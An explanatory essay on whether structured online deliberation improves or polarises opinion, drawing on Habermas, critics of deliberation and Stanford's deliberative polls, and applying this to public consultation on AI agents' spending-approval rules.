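# Does online deliberation improve or polarise considered opinion, and what does this imply for public input on AI behaviour?

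## What deliberation, considered opinion and polarisation mean

Online deliberation is discussion over the internet in which people give and weigh reasons before they judge a public question. Siu (2025) notes in *Let the Public Govern AI* that local and national governments have used deliberation for decades, on matters from electoral reform to abortion. AI companies have begun using it to learn how members of the public want AI models to behave. A typical question is whether an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks for a user, should need approval before it spends the user's money.

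The question already applies to a real product, ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026 and from which an AI agent can pay at an online checkout. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*, users can review the items and the total cost, then approve the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI also plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance, so that the agent can buy with less supervision. Users could reasonably have a say in how much less.

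When people answer quickly, most want an AI agent to ask before it acts if the stakes are high. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports early findings from a survey of more than a thousand people by the Collective Intelligence Project, which collects public views on AI. Around eight in ten said they preferred systems that ask first in such settings, for example when handling money, even if asking made the systems slower.

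Asking before every action has drawbacks besides slowness. OpenAI (2025) warns, in its published rules for its models, that users who must confirm every trivial action may start confirming everything out of habit, so that the approval step protects nobody. In the document's example of a middle course, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant proposes flights, a hotel, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, then asks once before booking anything. The case for asking more often is that instructions hidden in a website can mislead an agent, and some purchases are hard to undo. After considering these points, one person might move from "always ask" to "ask once per task, with a spending limit", while another might still say "always ask" but now have a reply to the worry about habit.

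*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people in the United States and India received briefing materials, talked in small groups and put questions to experts. Afterwards, they were wary of using agents in medical and financial matters, but more open to it with safeguards, such as requiring approval before the agent finalises an action. The survey and the forum had different participants and questions, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of discussion. But the survey respondents stated only a preference, while the forum participants gave a condition under which they would accept something they otherwise distrusted.

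### Deliberation, considered opinion and mini-publics

Deliberation is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons before judging a question. Two people who trade insults about AI companies are not deliberating, and neither are two negotiators who swap concessions without examining each other's reasons. Deliberation doesn't require agreement, so people who deliberate carefully may still vote on opposite sides.

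A considered opinion is the view a person holds after receiving balanced information and weighing the arguments for and against. An opinion is considered because of how the person reached it, so it may be identical to their earlier, quick opinion, and it may still be wrong.

The hardest part of the definition to meet is "balanced", because somebody has to choose what participants read. For the November 2025 forum, academics and civil society organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. A briefing on agents that dwelt on fraud and left out confirmation fatigue would leave participants with opinions they wrongly believed were considered.

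It is also unclear whose opinion a forum represents, since most users of an AI agent will never attend one and will use the agent with the opinions they already have. Organisers of deliberation answer that a small group can show what the wider public would think if it had the time and the information. This inference depends on the group resembling the public at the start.

This is why organisers often use a mini-public, a small group of citizens, usually selected at random, who meet to deliberate. Random selection keeps the meeting from filling up with enthusiasts and campaigners, and the small size makes it practical to give each member substantial time with the subject. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a mini-public for AI behaviour in the United States, with 100 people serving two-year terms after a three-month briefing. This council would choose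 three documents setting out how models should behave, from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 signatures. Companies could ignore the choice, but they would lose access to federal contracts that required one of the chosen documents.

### Three meanings of polarisation

When critics say that deliberation can polarise people, they may mean any of three things. Suppose participants rate how free an AI agent should be to spend money, from 0 (it must ask every time) to 10 (it never has to ask).

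Group polarisation is the tendency of a group, after discussion, to move further in the direction its members already leaned. For example, four people might start at 2, 3, 3 and 4, all on the cautious side of the midpoint, and end at 1, 1, 2 and 2 after an hour's discussion. Their average would fall from 3 to 1.5. The gap between the most and least cautious members would also shrink from two points to one, so an organiser who looked only for agreement would count the discussion as a success.

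Whether it is one depends on why they moved. The four may have learned about hidden instructions on websites, which is a good reason for caution. Or each may have spent the hour hearing the other three argue for a view they already shared. The scores would be the same in both cases, and much of the debate over deliberation is about how to tell the two cases apart.

Divergence is when opinions move apart, towards two or more opposed poles. For example, four people start at 3, 4, 6 and 7 and finish at 1, 2, 8 and 9. Their average is 5 both before and after, so a report that gave only averages would show no change. But the gap between the cautious pair's average and the permissive pair's average has grown from three points to seven.

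Group polarisation in separate like-minded groups, meaning groups whose members start on the same side of the question, can make the population as a whole diverge. Suppose the cautious four from the earlier example are in one online room, and four people who start at 6, 7, 7 and 8 are in another. If the second room shifts as far as the first but in the opposite direction, its members end at 8, 8, 9 and 9. People within each room now agree more than they did, but the two rooms' averages have moved apart, from 3 and 7 to 1.5 and 8.5.

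Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust between political or social groups, as distinct from disagreement on issues. Setälä and O'Flynn (2024) note that researchers have linked the form based on party identification to failures of representative democracy and to democratic backsliding. The people at 3, 4, 6 and 7 could leave a discussion with the same scores but a lower view of one another, or they could move apart on the issue but respect the other side more. A consultation that measures only what people think about agents would miss either change in how they regard one another.

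### Why a developer might ask the public

The answers to such questions could inform behaviour specifications, the documents in which the large developers now set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. Anthropic's is a constitution for its model Claude. The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is described in its own text as a detailed account of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names humans as the Model Spec's primary audience, people who might want to inspect the rules and argue about them. Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for Claude and uses it in training, where Claude draws on it to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. Both companies concede that their models do not always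 behave as the documents describe.

A specification mixes fixed rules with defaults. In the Model Spec, users cannot override the rules against contributing to catastrophic harm, but they can change the assistant's tone by asking. OpenAI added its principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). They require an assistant to work within limits that it and the user both understand, covering which sub-goals it may pursue, how much time or money it may spend and when it must stop for approval. This rule is fixed but the limits can vary, so a developer still has to decide whether the default should be approval for each purchase or one budget for a whole trip.

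Developers and their advisers give several reasons for taking such decisions to the public. The most basic is that the decisions are partly about values. OpenAI argues that a more intelligent model would not solve the problem, because intelligence alone does not settle ethical trade-offs. Another reason is that a default applies to everyone who never changes it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) opens by stating that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from CDDRL, Stanford's centre for research on democracy, makes a similar argument on principle, claiming that people affected by a policy have a right to discuss it and to understand the reasons for it.

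Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, describes widespread public anxiety about AI and little trust in either the US government or technology executives, and argues that consultation could ease the anxiety and increase adoption. Rose works at IBM, which has a clear commercial interest in adoption. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), which summarises the November 2025 forum that Meta helped to organise, presents consultation as a way for companies to find out what people expect.

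These motives call for different kinds of opinion. A company that wants to know whether customers will tolerate a spending default may learn more from their quick reactions, since it will face those at launch. If it wants to justify a value judgement to the people affected, it has a stronger case if those people saw the arguments before giving their opinions. In either case, the developer usually keeps the final decision. For example, after its own survey, OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others and rejected the rest.

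### Forms of online input

Organisers collect opinions on AI behaviour online in four main ways:

- **Open comment or survey:** each person answers alone, in free text or by choosing among options that the organiser has written.
- **Statement voting:** participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, without replying.
- **Deliberative poll:** a representative sample answers a survey before and after briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts, usually alongside a control group that does not deliberate.
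- **AI-mediated discussion:** an AI system facilitates the exchange, summarises it or drafts statements for the group, as on a platform for Washington, D.C. in The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), where an AI moderator writes a consensus statement and the questions for the next round.

Surveys and statement voting involve no discussion, so they largely avoid the risk that discussion will harden opinion, but they also give people little help in forming a considered opinion. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in its survey, in which participants judged behaviours one at a time without weighing one principle against another. Two of the listed methods, deliberative polls and AI-mediated discussion, can overlap. The November 2025 forum was a deliberative poll held on a platform that uses AI to assist the discussion.

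### The positions in dispute

Some people hold that discussion improves opinion. Siu, who is associate director of the Stanford lab and has organised hundreds of deliberative polls, writes that she can say "with certainty" that deliberation leaves people better informed and better equipped to weigh competing trade-offs. She has a professional stake in the method, but many others share her view. *Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues, 2023), a review across several disciplines, reports that exchanging arguments in a group can change opinions and improve relations between opposed camps. On this view, deliberation works against both divergence and affective polarisation because it exposes participants to arguments and people they would otherwise have avoided.

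*Deliberation and polarization* acknowledges that results in social psychology and communication studies conflict with the hopeful ones, since encounters between groups can also drive them further apart. People who talk mainly with those who agree with them hear mostly reasons for what they already believed, and people who meet opponents may defend their views instead of examining them. If discussion normally goes this way, a developer that replaced a survey with a forum would pay more for a less reliable answer.

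A third group of researchers doubts that discussion has a single effect and studies how the organiser arranges it. Experiments on framing, the way a text presents an issue, lend this some support. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson found in 2003 that conversation could cancel the influence of a one-sided framing if participants had read different versions, but not if they had all read the same one. For a consultation about agents and money, this would shift attention to who is in each group, what they have read beforehand and who or what moderates.

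## Habermas's conditions for good discussion

If the effect of discussion depends on how organisers arrange it, they need a standard for arranging it well. The most influential one comes from Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist. He held that an agreement deserves respect when people reach it by exchanging reasons under fair conditions. The "Habermas Machine", an AI system that researchers named after him, drafts statements of common ground for people who disagree. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) examines this system.

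### Convincing people and making them comply

Habermas distinguished communicative action from strategic action. In communicative action, people coordinate what they do by reaching an understanding that each accepts for reasons. In strategic action, a person influences others to get a result he or she wants. Epoché Magazine (2023) describes this as the difference between convincing people of something and causing them to go along with it, as a repressive government does with threats.

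Strategic action can be much milder than that. Suppose a forum is discussing how freely AI agents should spend money, and one participant works for a payments company that earns a fee on every purchase. She acts communicatively if she argues for fewer approval steps because she thinks users would benefit, and would change her mind if she heard a better argument, but strategically if she picks whichever statistics will persuade the other participants. She might sound the same either way. Habermas thought that this kind of strategic speech works only because listeners wrongly assume the speaker wants to reach an understanding with them.

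Habermas also tended to describe strategic actors as selfish. Several critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* object that people can act strategically for others' benefit and cooperate while doing so. A campaigner who exaggerates the dangers of AI agents to protect elderly people from fraud has a generous motive, but she still bypasses her listeners' judgement. A forum should therefore be concerned with how speakers try to influence people, whatever their motives.

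According to Habermas, anyone who speaks in earnest makes three claims at once: that what she says is true, that it is right by the norms that apply, and that she is sincere. Suppose she says, "Companies should make agents ask before every purchase, because websites can trick them." A listener can ask whether websites really can trick agents, whether a company should impose the extra step on customers who don't want it, and whether the speaker believes what she is saying. By speaking, she has implicitly promised to give reasons if asked. Critics doubt that there are exactly three such claims, since listeners also reject remarks for their tone or volume. But the three need different kinds of support. Evidence can settle whether websites can trick agents, while defending the extra step requires an argument about what companies owe their customers. Sincerity is harder to establish, and listeners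 mostly judge it by what the speaker does later.

### The rules of discourse

People usually accept such claims without comment. When somebody disputes one, they may start to argue, and Habermas reserved the word "discourse" for argument that aims to restore agreement through reasons. Some of its rules are logical, such as the rule against contradicting oneself. Others oblige each speaker to assert only what she believes and to give reasons on request, or at least explain why she won't. To protect the discussion from coercion and inequality, Habermas borrowed a further set from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

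1. Anyone able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs.
3. Nobody may use coercion, inside or outside the discussion, to stop a speaker from exercising these rights.

The second rule is demanding because it would let a participant in a forum on spending limits argue that companies should not sell purchasing agents at all. A company that controlled the agenda might treat that argument as off topic.

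Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, gave a similar list of four conditions. Nobody may exclude a person who could contribute something relevant, everyone has an equal chance to contribute, participants mean what they say, and only the better reasons decide whether they answer "yes" or "no". This last condition rules out pressure from within the group as well as from outside, so it is not met if a participant stays silent for fear of looking foolish.

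Habermas believed that people already commit themselves to these rules whenever they argue, and he identified the rules by looking for self-contradictions. Somebody who says "We convinced everyone, once we had removed the people who disagreed" undermines his own claim, because "convinced" implies that the opponents had a chance to object. Habermas used this test to find the rules but did not think it proved them.

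### Why such an agreement would carry authority

When a society's members share no religion or way of life, they cannot settle a moral dispute by appealing to a common tradition. Habermas argued that they still share the practice of giving reasons, so a rule's authority has to come from how they argue about it. Under his discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it as a participant in such an argument. Under a second principle, they would have to accept the foreseeable consequences, for each person's interests and values, of everyone following the norm.

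The four conditions are meant to make the result depend on the argument. If everyone can take part on equal terms, people will object to reasons that serve only another group, so the reasons that survive should give equal weight to everyone's interests. If nobody lies or applies pressure, only reasons can affect the outcome.

Agreement in Habermas's sense requires people to think that what they agree to is justified. Shoppers who accept looser approval rules in exchange for a discount have made a bargain instead, and may want the old rules back when the discount ends.

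Agreement also counts for more with norms than with facts. If a forum agrees that hidden instructions can mislead an AI agent, its agreement is at most a sign that the claim is true, and a security test could refute the claim. If the forum agrees under the right conditions that agents must ask before spending money, its agreement helps make that rule valid. Participants can be wrong in both cases, and Habermas expected them to defend their conclusions against later objections.

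Habermas also insisted that people hold the discussion rather than imagine it. Kant thought a person could test a moral rule alone, by asking whether everyone could will it. In his introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), Thomas McCarthy explains that Habermas replaced this private test with a public one, in which people put themselves in each other's place and each can answer "yes" or "no". By this standard, a developer's staff could not justify a rule simply by imagining what users would accept.

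The weakest step in Habermas's argument is from rules of argument to rules of conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he never made clear how his two principles relate, although he tried to derive each from the other. A sceptic could accept that a fair argument lets everyone speak, yet deny that a fair rule must suit everyone's interests equally. An organiser who wants to claim authority for a forum's conclusions may therefore need a separate moral commitment to equality.

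### What the conditions do if nobody meets them

No actual discussion meets all of these conditions. A forum cannot include everyone a rule for ChatGPT would affect, and its organisers cannot confirm that participants are sincere or free of private fears. They also have to end the discussion at some point, whereas Habermas's account of justification assumes that an argument could always continue. An equal chance to speak is the condition they can come closest to meeting.

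The ideal can still serve as a standard for criticism. Habermas's early work on the public sphere, the part of social life in which private people discuss public affairs, describes the coffee houses and salons of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Their members claimed to set rank aside and welcome any literate person, but almost all of them were educated men with property. Habermas called this public sphere both an ideal and an ideology, because the principle of openness made the gatherings look open while also giving excluded people a reason to demand entry. Similarly, if three people did most of the talking in a forum on AI behaviour, other participants could object by citing the forum's stated promise of equal voice.

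The standard is less helpful to an organiser who can meet only some of the conditions. Bringing opponents into a group makes it more inclusive, but if the majority talks over them, the discussion may be no better than one among people who agree. Researchers have to measure the quality of the discussion to find out whether it is better.

### Measuring the quality of discussion

Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published the best-known measure, the Discourse Quality Index, in 2003, and illustrated it on a debate in the British House of Commons. Coders read each speech, look for a demand (a proposal about what people should or should not do) and score how the speaker supports it and treats others. Consider how they might score this invented comment from an online forum:

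"An agent should have to ask before it spends more than $50. Websites can hide instructions that trick an agent into buying things, and a prompt lets the owner stop the payment. People here are right that we start ignoring prompts if we get too many, so I'd set a limit rather than have the agent ask every time."

| Category | Scale | Score | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: someone interrupts the speaker; 1: no interruption | 1 | Nobody can interrupt a written comment |
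| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no clear link to the demand; 2: one complete justification; 3: two or more | 3 | One complete reason for prompts and one for the limit |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to one group's interests; 1: neutral; 2: appeals to the common good or to helping the worst off | 1 | Mentions neither a group nor the common good |
| Respect for groups the policy would help | 0: negative; 1: neutral; 2: explicitly positive | 1 | No comment on any group |
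| Respect for others' demands | 0: negative; 1: neutral; 2: explicitly positive | 1 | Does not praise or attack the demand for fewer prompts |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: belittles them; 2: acknowledges them neutrally; 3: values them | 3 | Concedes that people ignore frequent prompts |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a fixed position; 1: proposes a compromise that belongs to another debate; 2: proposes one for the present debate | 2 | Offers a limit between "always" and "never" |

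These scores cover only part of what Habermas asked for. Coders do not check whether a reason is true, so the comment would score equally well even if websites could not trick agents. Steenbergen and colleagues also left out sincerity because a coder cannot observe it, so the payments employee could earn top marks for a speech she did not believe.

Lincoln Dahlberg, writing in 2001, applied Habermas's conditions to whole online forums. His six criteria were:

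- independence from state and commercial power
- exchange and criticism of reasoned claims
- reflexivity, meaning that participants examine their own assumptions
- an effort to see the matter from others' positions
- sincerity, including openness about one's interests
- inclusion and equality

Coders who scored only individual comments would miss the criterion of independence, since a forum full of courteous, well-argued posts might belong to a company with a stake in the answer. Dahlberg found vigorous argument in many online forums, but also little self-examination, poor listening, domination by a few participants and growing commercial control. He thought organisers could reduce some of these problems, and gave the example of Minnesota E-Democracy, an email forum that required real names and limited how often each person could post.

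### An experiment with equal turns

Ahn and Min (2021), in *Making Cross-Cutting Exposure More Deliberative*, tested two of the conditions. They asked whether contact with people who hold opposing views (cross-cutting exposure) improves an online discussion by itself or only when everyone has an equal chance to speak. The topic was South Korea's ban on abortion, which had already produced much hostility online.

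The researchers recruited 48 people, mostly students at universities in Seoul. Because few students strongly supported the ban, the researchers recruited more supporters at rallies. A few days before the discussion, everyone received a ten-page document with the main arguments on each side. Participants then joined one of six eight-person text chats under pseudonyms on KakaoTalk, South Korea's most popular messaging service. Two chats had equal numbers for and against the ban, and the other four had a majority of six to two. Each discussion lasted 30 minutes.

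In all six chats, a facilitator kept time and could intervene against unpleasant language. In three of them, the facilitator also applied an equality rule, inviting each person by name to give an opinion at the start, middle and end. Participants could decline by answering "no opinion", and could write freely between rounds. The researchers counted the reasons each person gave, along with expressions of respect and appeals to common interests, using categories close to those of the Discourse Quality Index.

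Exposure to opponents had no significant effect on either measure. The equality rule increased the number of reasons people gave, especially among those in a minority of two against six. The combined effect of the rule and being in the minority was only just statistically significant (p = 0.050), and a similar pattern for civility was not significant (p = 0.096). Under the rule, both majority and minority members of lopsided groups also expressed more intention to take part in political activity on gender issues.

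People who faced the most opponents showed less empathy with the other side than those who faced the fewest, with average scores of about 17 and 31, which is the opposite of what supporters of deliberation would hope. The equality rule did not narrow the gap. Tolerance did not change significantly with either condition.

The finding about minorities rests on only eight people, four with the rule and four without. Part of the effect may also be mechanical, since anyone a facilitator asks three times for an opinion will probably write down more reasons. Ahn and Min report no second measure of opinion on the ban, so their experiment cannot show whether anyone's view became better considered or more extreme. The experiment gives organisers of text-based forums an easy way to draw arguments from outnumbered participants, but no reason to expect those participants to feel warmer towards their opponents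 afterwards.

### Habermas's doubts about digital publics

Habermas was pessimistic about online discussion. In a 2006 paper on political communication, he argued that the mass media could still support public reasoning if they were independent of the state and the market, and if citizens could answer back. He mentioned the internet mainly in a footnote. He thought online communication clearly served democracy when it broke an authoritarian regime's censorship. In liberal democracies, he expected millions of scattered chat rooms to split a large public focused on the same issues into many isolated ones.

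Habermas developed this worry in his book on a new structural transformation of the public sphere, published in German in 2022. He compared digital platforms to printing, which made everyone a potential reader, though most people took centuries to learn to read. Platforms have made everyone a potential author, and users have had only a few years to learn that role. Newspaper editors select, check and answer for what they publish, but platforms do not accept the same responsibility for what they distribute. Users may come to treat a circle of like-minded people as the public. Habermas wanted platforms to be legally liable for false information they spread, even if they did not write it.

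These doubts apply much more to open networks than to organised forums. An organiser supplies much of what Habermas thought platforms lacked by selecting participants at random, checking a briefing for balance and employing facilitators. But the wider public will usually hear about the forum's conclusions through those platforms, without the briefing or the discussion.

### Whether calm argument favours the privileged

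Lynn Sanders argued in her 1997 essay *Against Deliberation* that people who are invited to speak may still not be heard. Groups tend to reward calm, general, well-organised argument, and people with more education and status have had more practice at it. Suppose a carer tells a forum, "An app emptied my mother's account, and I don't want any of these things near her money." A product manager then compares fraud rates across payment methods. Others may treat his contribution as an argument and hers as an anecdote, even though she has raised a risk that doesn't show up in his averages. Sanders proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their own situation without having to argue for the common good.

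Later studies support part of her complaint. Marlène Gerber found in 2015 that women, working-class participants and people from newer EU member states spoke less in the small groups of a Europe-wide deliberative poll. In a 2021 experiment by Edana Beauvais, female students were more likely to change their opinion after reading a counterargument under a man's name than after reading the same text under a woman's. Equal speaking turns could reduce the inequality Gerber measured, but would not affect how listeners judge what they hear.

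In a related criticism, Iris Marion Young argued that people can be present in a discussion and still have no influence because others dismiss their way of speaking. She wanted theorists to recognise greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as proper parts of political communication. She also warned that participants may share assumptions that favour powerful groups without noticing it, and that even a courteous and equal exchange would then leave those assumptions unchallenged.

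Many defenders of deliberation have accepted the point about style. André Bächtiger and colleagues argued in 2010 that storytelling has a legitimate place in deliberation, particularly at certain stages. Habermas's rules already allow people to express attitudes, desires and needs, and his second principle refers to each person's values as well as interests. Francesca Polletta and John Lee found that participants in online forums about rebuilding the World Trade Center site in New York often told stories to support views they thought others were neglecting. But participants had mixed feelings about stories, and told fewer of them when discussing concrete policy decisions, when neglected views would have most needed support.

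The choice of measure affects this dispute too. Under the Discourse Quality Index, the carer's comment would probably score 1 for justification, because she gives a reason but does not explain how it supports her demand. Ahn and Min counted experiences and feelings as reasons, so the same comment would have added to the rationality score in their study.

### Whether consensus hides conflict

Chantal Mouffe's objection would remain even if everyone spoke in the same style. She regards conflict as a permanent part of politics because people's interests and identities are opposed. She argues that when a group announces a rational consensus, it has usually left somebody out or labelled their position unreasonable. She thinks democracy should let opponents fight openly while accepting each other's right to do so. On her view, a forum's agreement on "ask once per task" could hide a conflict between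 people who want convenient agents and people who want none.

Defenders reply that deliberation does not have to end in consensus. Habermas accepted fair compromise where people's interests conflict, and saw a majority vote as a pause in an argument that the minority may reopen. Jane Mansbridge and colleagues went further in 2010 and counted open statements of self-interest as part of deliberation, as long as nobody uses coercion. They argued that people find it harder to exploit others when everyone's interests are known.

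In a French case, discussion brought a conflict into the open. Marion Carrel studied a workshop where residents of working-class neighbourhoods met officials to discuss how public housing was allocated. The organisers did not press for consensus, and residents described their bad experiences with the system. As they discussed these experiences together, the residents turned private grievances into political demands, although only some stayed politically active afterwards.

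An AI company could follow this approach by publishing the minority's reasons beside the majority's recommendation. That would answer only part of Mouffe's objection, because the published reasons would leave out any position the organiser had ruled off topic before the first session.

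## The case that structured discussion improves opinion

No forum meets all of Habermas's conditions, but some political scientists think a forum can improve opinion by meeting several of them well. James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, and Alice Siu, both at Stanford, defend this view. Michael Neblo of Ohio State University has tested it in online discussions arranged with members of the US Congress. They accept that everyday political talk is often poor, but blame this on conditions that an organiser can change.

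One of these conditions is that people have little incentive to study public questions, which the economist Anthony Downs called "rational ignorance" in 1957. One vote among millions is very unlikely to affect the result, so a voter gains little by learning about the issue. Someone answering a survey about AI agents is in the same position, and will probably not look up how websites can trick an agent before answering. What she does know may also be one-sided, because people mostly talk with those who agree with them and follow news that suits their views.

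Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, argue that a small group changes both conditions. A participant is one voice in about a dozen and has to explain her view to people who may not share it. They cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who concluded that people try to be accurate, and not just to defend what they already think, when they expect to justify their judgements or believe those judgements will have consequences. If partisans disagree partly because neither side has seriously considered the other's arguments, discussing both sides' arguments should bring them closer. The most committed partisans might move furthest, since they may have heard the least from the other side.

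### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers of a deliberative poll proceed as follows:

1. They recruit a random sample of the relevant public, balanced by characteristics such as age and region. They need several hundred people, so that they can check how well the sample matches the public and measure changes in opinion reliably.
2. Everyone answers a questionnaire before seeing any material from the project.
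3. Participants receive a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the topic has checked it for balance and accuracy.
4. The organisers assign participants at random to small groups. A trained moderator raises the arguments on both sides, asks for others and gives no hint of his or her own view.
5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views, who answer them in front of all the participants.
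6. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in private.
7. A control group answers the questionnaire at about the same times, without the briefing or the discussion. If events in the news change everyone's opinion, the change will show up in this group too.

Organisers of citizens' juries ask the jurors, who number up to two dozen, to agree on a recommendation. Participants in a deliberative poll make no group decision, and moderators do not even ask for a show of hands. In a poll on AI agents, a participant whose whole group wanted looser spending rules could go along with the others in conversation and still mark "always ask" on her questionnaire, and the researchers would count the answer she gave in private.

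Bringing hundreds of people to one place is expensive, so Stanford built a video platform with automated moderation, described in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025). About ten people meet in each room and queue to speak for up to 45 seconds at a time. The software prompts people who have not spoken, intervenes when people use uncivil language and takes the group through the proposals, with some initial arguments for and against each. It also produces a transcript and helps the group choose its two most important questions for the experts.

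The software polls group members on whether they have discussed a proposal enough and covered both sides. The developers call the platform "AI-assisted" because the members, not the software, decide when they have finished with a proposal. Participants have rated the platform at least as highly as human moderators, which shows that they liked the format but not that they reasoned well in it.

### America in One Room

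The best-known deliberative poll, America in One Room, took place in person. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, recruited them along with a control group of 844. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in the same groups of about 13 throughout. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the event.

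Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided Republicans and Democrats most sharply. To qualify, a proposal needed a rating of 0 from at least 15% of one party and a rating of 10 from at least 15% of the other. In each party, most of those who took a position also had to be on the same side of the scale as the members who gave that extreme rating.

The parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. The researchers counted the movement as statistically significant on 19, including one, on rejoining a Pacific trade agreement, where the gap itself did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up in favour. The control group's opinions barely changed. These are the average ratings for six of the proposals:

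| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
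| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 → 7.94 | 3.50 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

On 21 of the 26 proposals, by the researchers' count, only one of the two parties moderated its position. On refugees, Democrats moved further in the direction they already leaned, which on its own would count as group polarisation. But Republicans moved even further in the same direction, so the gap narrowed. Both parties turned against the bond for newborns, with Democratic support falling from 62% to 21%.

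This pattern suggests that participants were responding to arguments about each proposal, not just compromising out of politeness. Democrats worried about the national debt, and about imposing a single minimum wage on places with different conditions. On immigration, many participants discussed the situations of relatives or acquaintances without legal status. Sanders wanted more room for this kind of testimony. But the ratings would look much the same if the briefing or the experts had favoured one side of a proposal, so this interpretation depends on how well the advisory committee kept them balanced.

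Participants who began at 0 or 10 moved closer to their opponents on all 26 proposals. Some of this was inevitable, because a person at the end of a scale can only move inwards. However, the same was true of people in the control group who started at the extremes, and the deliberators moved significantly more than they did on every proposal.

### Feelings about the other party

The researchers also measured affective polarisation by asking participants to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer", where higher scores mean warmer feelings. Over the weekend, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, though both sides still felt cool towards each other. Neither figure changed significantly in the control group.

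Fishkin and colleagues explain this change with the psychologist Gordon Allport's contact hypothesis, which holds that contact between hostile groups reduces prejudice under four conditions: equal status, common goals, cooperation and support from an institution. The small groups in Dallas came close to meeting these conditions, since Republicans and Democrats had to agree on questions for the experts. After an earlier deliberative poll in Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics each rated the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason.

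People with the most extreme opinions warmed the most to the other party. Among Republicans who had chosen 0 or 10 on at least 16 of the 26 proposals, the average rating of Democrats rose from 5 to 29. That group had only ten members, and people who start near zero have more room to rise. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that meeting opponents makes committed partisans more hostile.

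### The online event on climate and energy

In 2021, Stanford and NORC repeated the exercise on the automated platform, with climate and energy as the only topic. 962 people deliberated in 104 small groups, while a control group of 661 only answered the questionnaires. Opinions changed significantly on 66 of the 72 policy questions. The researchers picked out 27 questions on which at least 15% of each party had started at opposite extremes, and on 22 of these the change was significant compared with the control group.

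Almost all the movement was towards doing more about climate change, and Republicans who had been most sceptical moved furthest. On many questions, Republican support for action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats moved away from their usual position on nuclear power, becoming more favourable to new plants, and most Republicans remained wary of phasing out oil and gas by 2050.

People who became more worried about the environment, or more convinced of certain statements about climate change, also changed their views on policy more. The researchers treat this as evidence that participants changed their minds for identifiable reasons. This evidence is stronger for some statements than for others. One is that human emissions are raising temperatures, which is well established. Another is that failing to act will threaten human life on earth within the next century, which is vaguer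 and easier to dispute, so participants who came to agree with it more had not necessarily learned a fact.

The event shows that opinions can change substantially without a trip to Dallas or a human moderator, but it doesn't show how much the discussion itself contributed.

### Separating talk from briefing

A control group that receives nothing cannot show which part of a deliberative poll changed people's opinions. The participants in Dallas read a briefing, questioned experts, spent a weekend with strangers and knew the media were interested. If the briefing alone changed their opinions, a developer could email one to a sample of users and survey them afterwards, without paying for a forum.

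Researchers can test whether discussion itself changes opinion by adding a group that receives the information but does not discuss it. If that group's opinions change as much as those of the people who also discuss it, the discussion has added nothing. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only information showed little or no change in opinion. They also warn that information alone can "backfire" by making partisans hold their views more firmly, but *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* acknowledges in a footnote that later researchers had difficulty replicating this effect.

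A more demanding comparison adds people who think hard about the information on their own. The political theorist Robert Goodin argues that each person weighs reasons in her own head and that conversation mainly prompts her to do so, which means she could also deliberate by imagining other people's positions. This is close to the private test that Habermas rejected in Kant. Others reply that a person arguing with a real opponent has to answer objections she would not have thought of or would have preferred to ignore.

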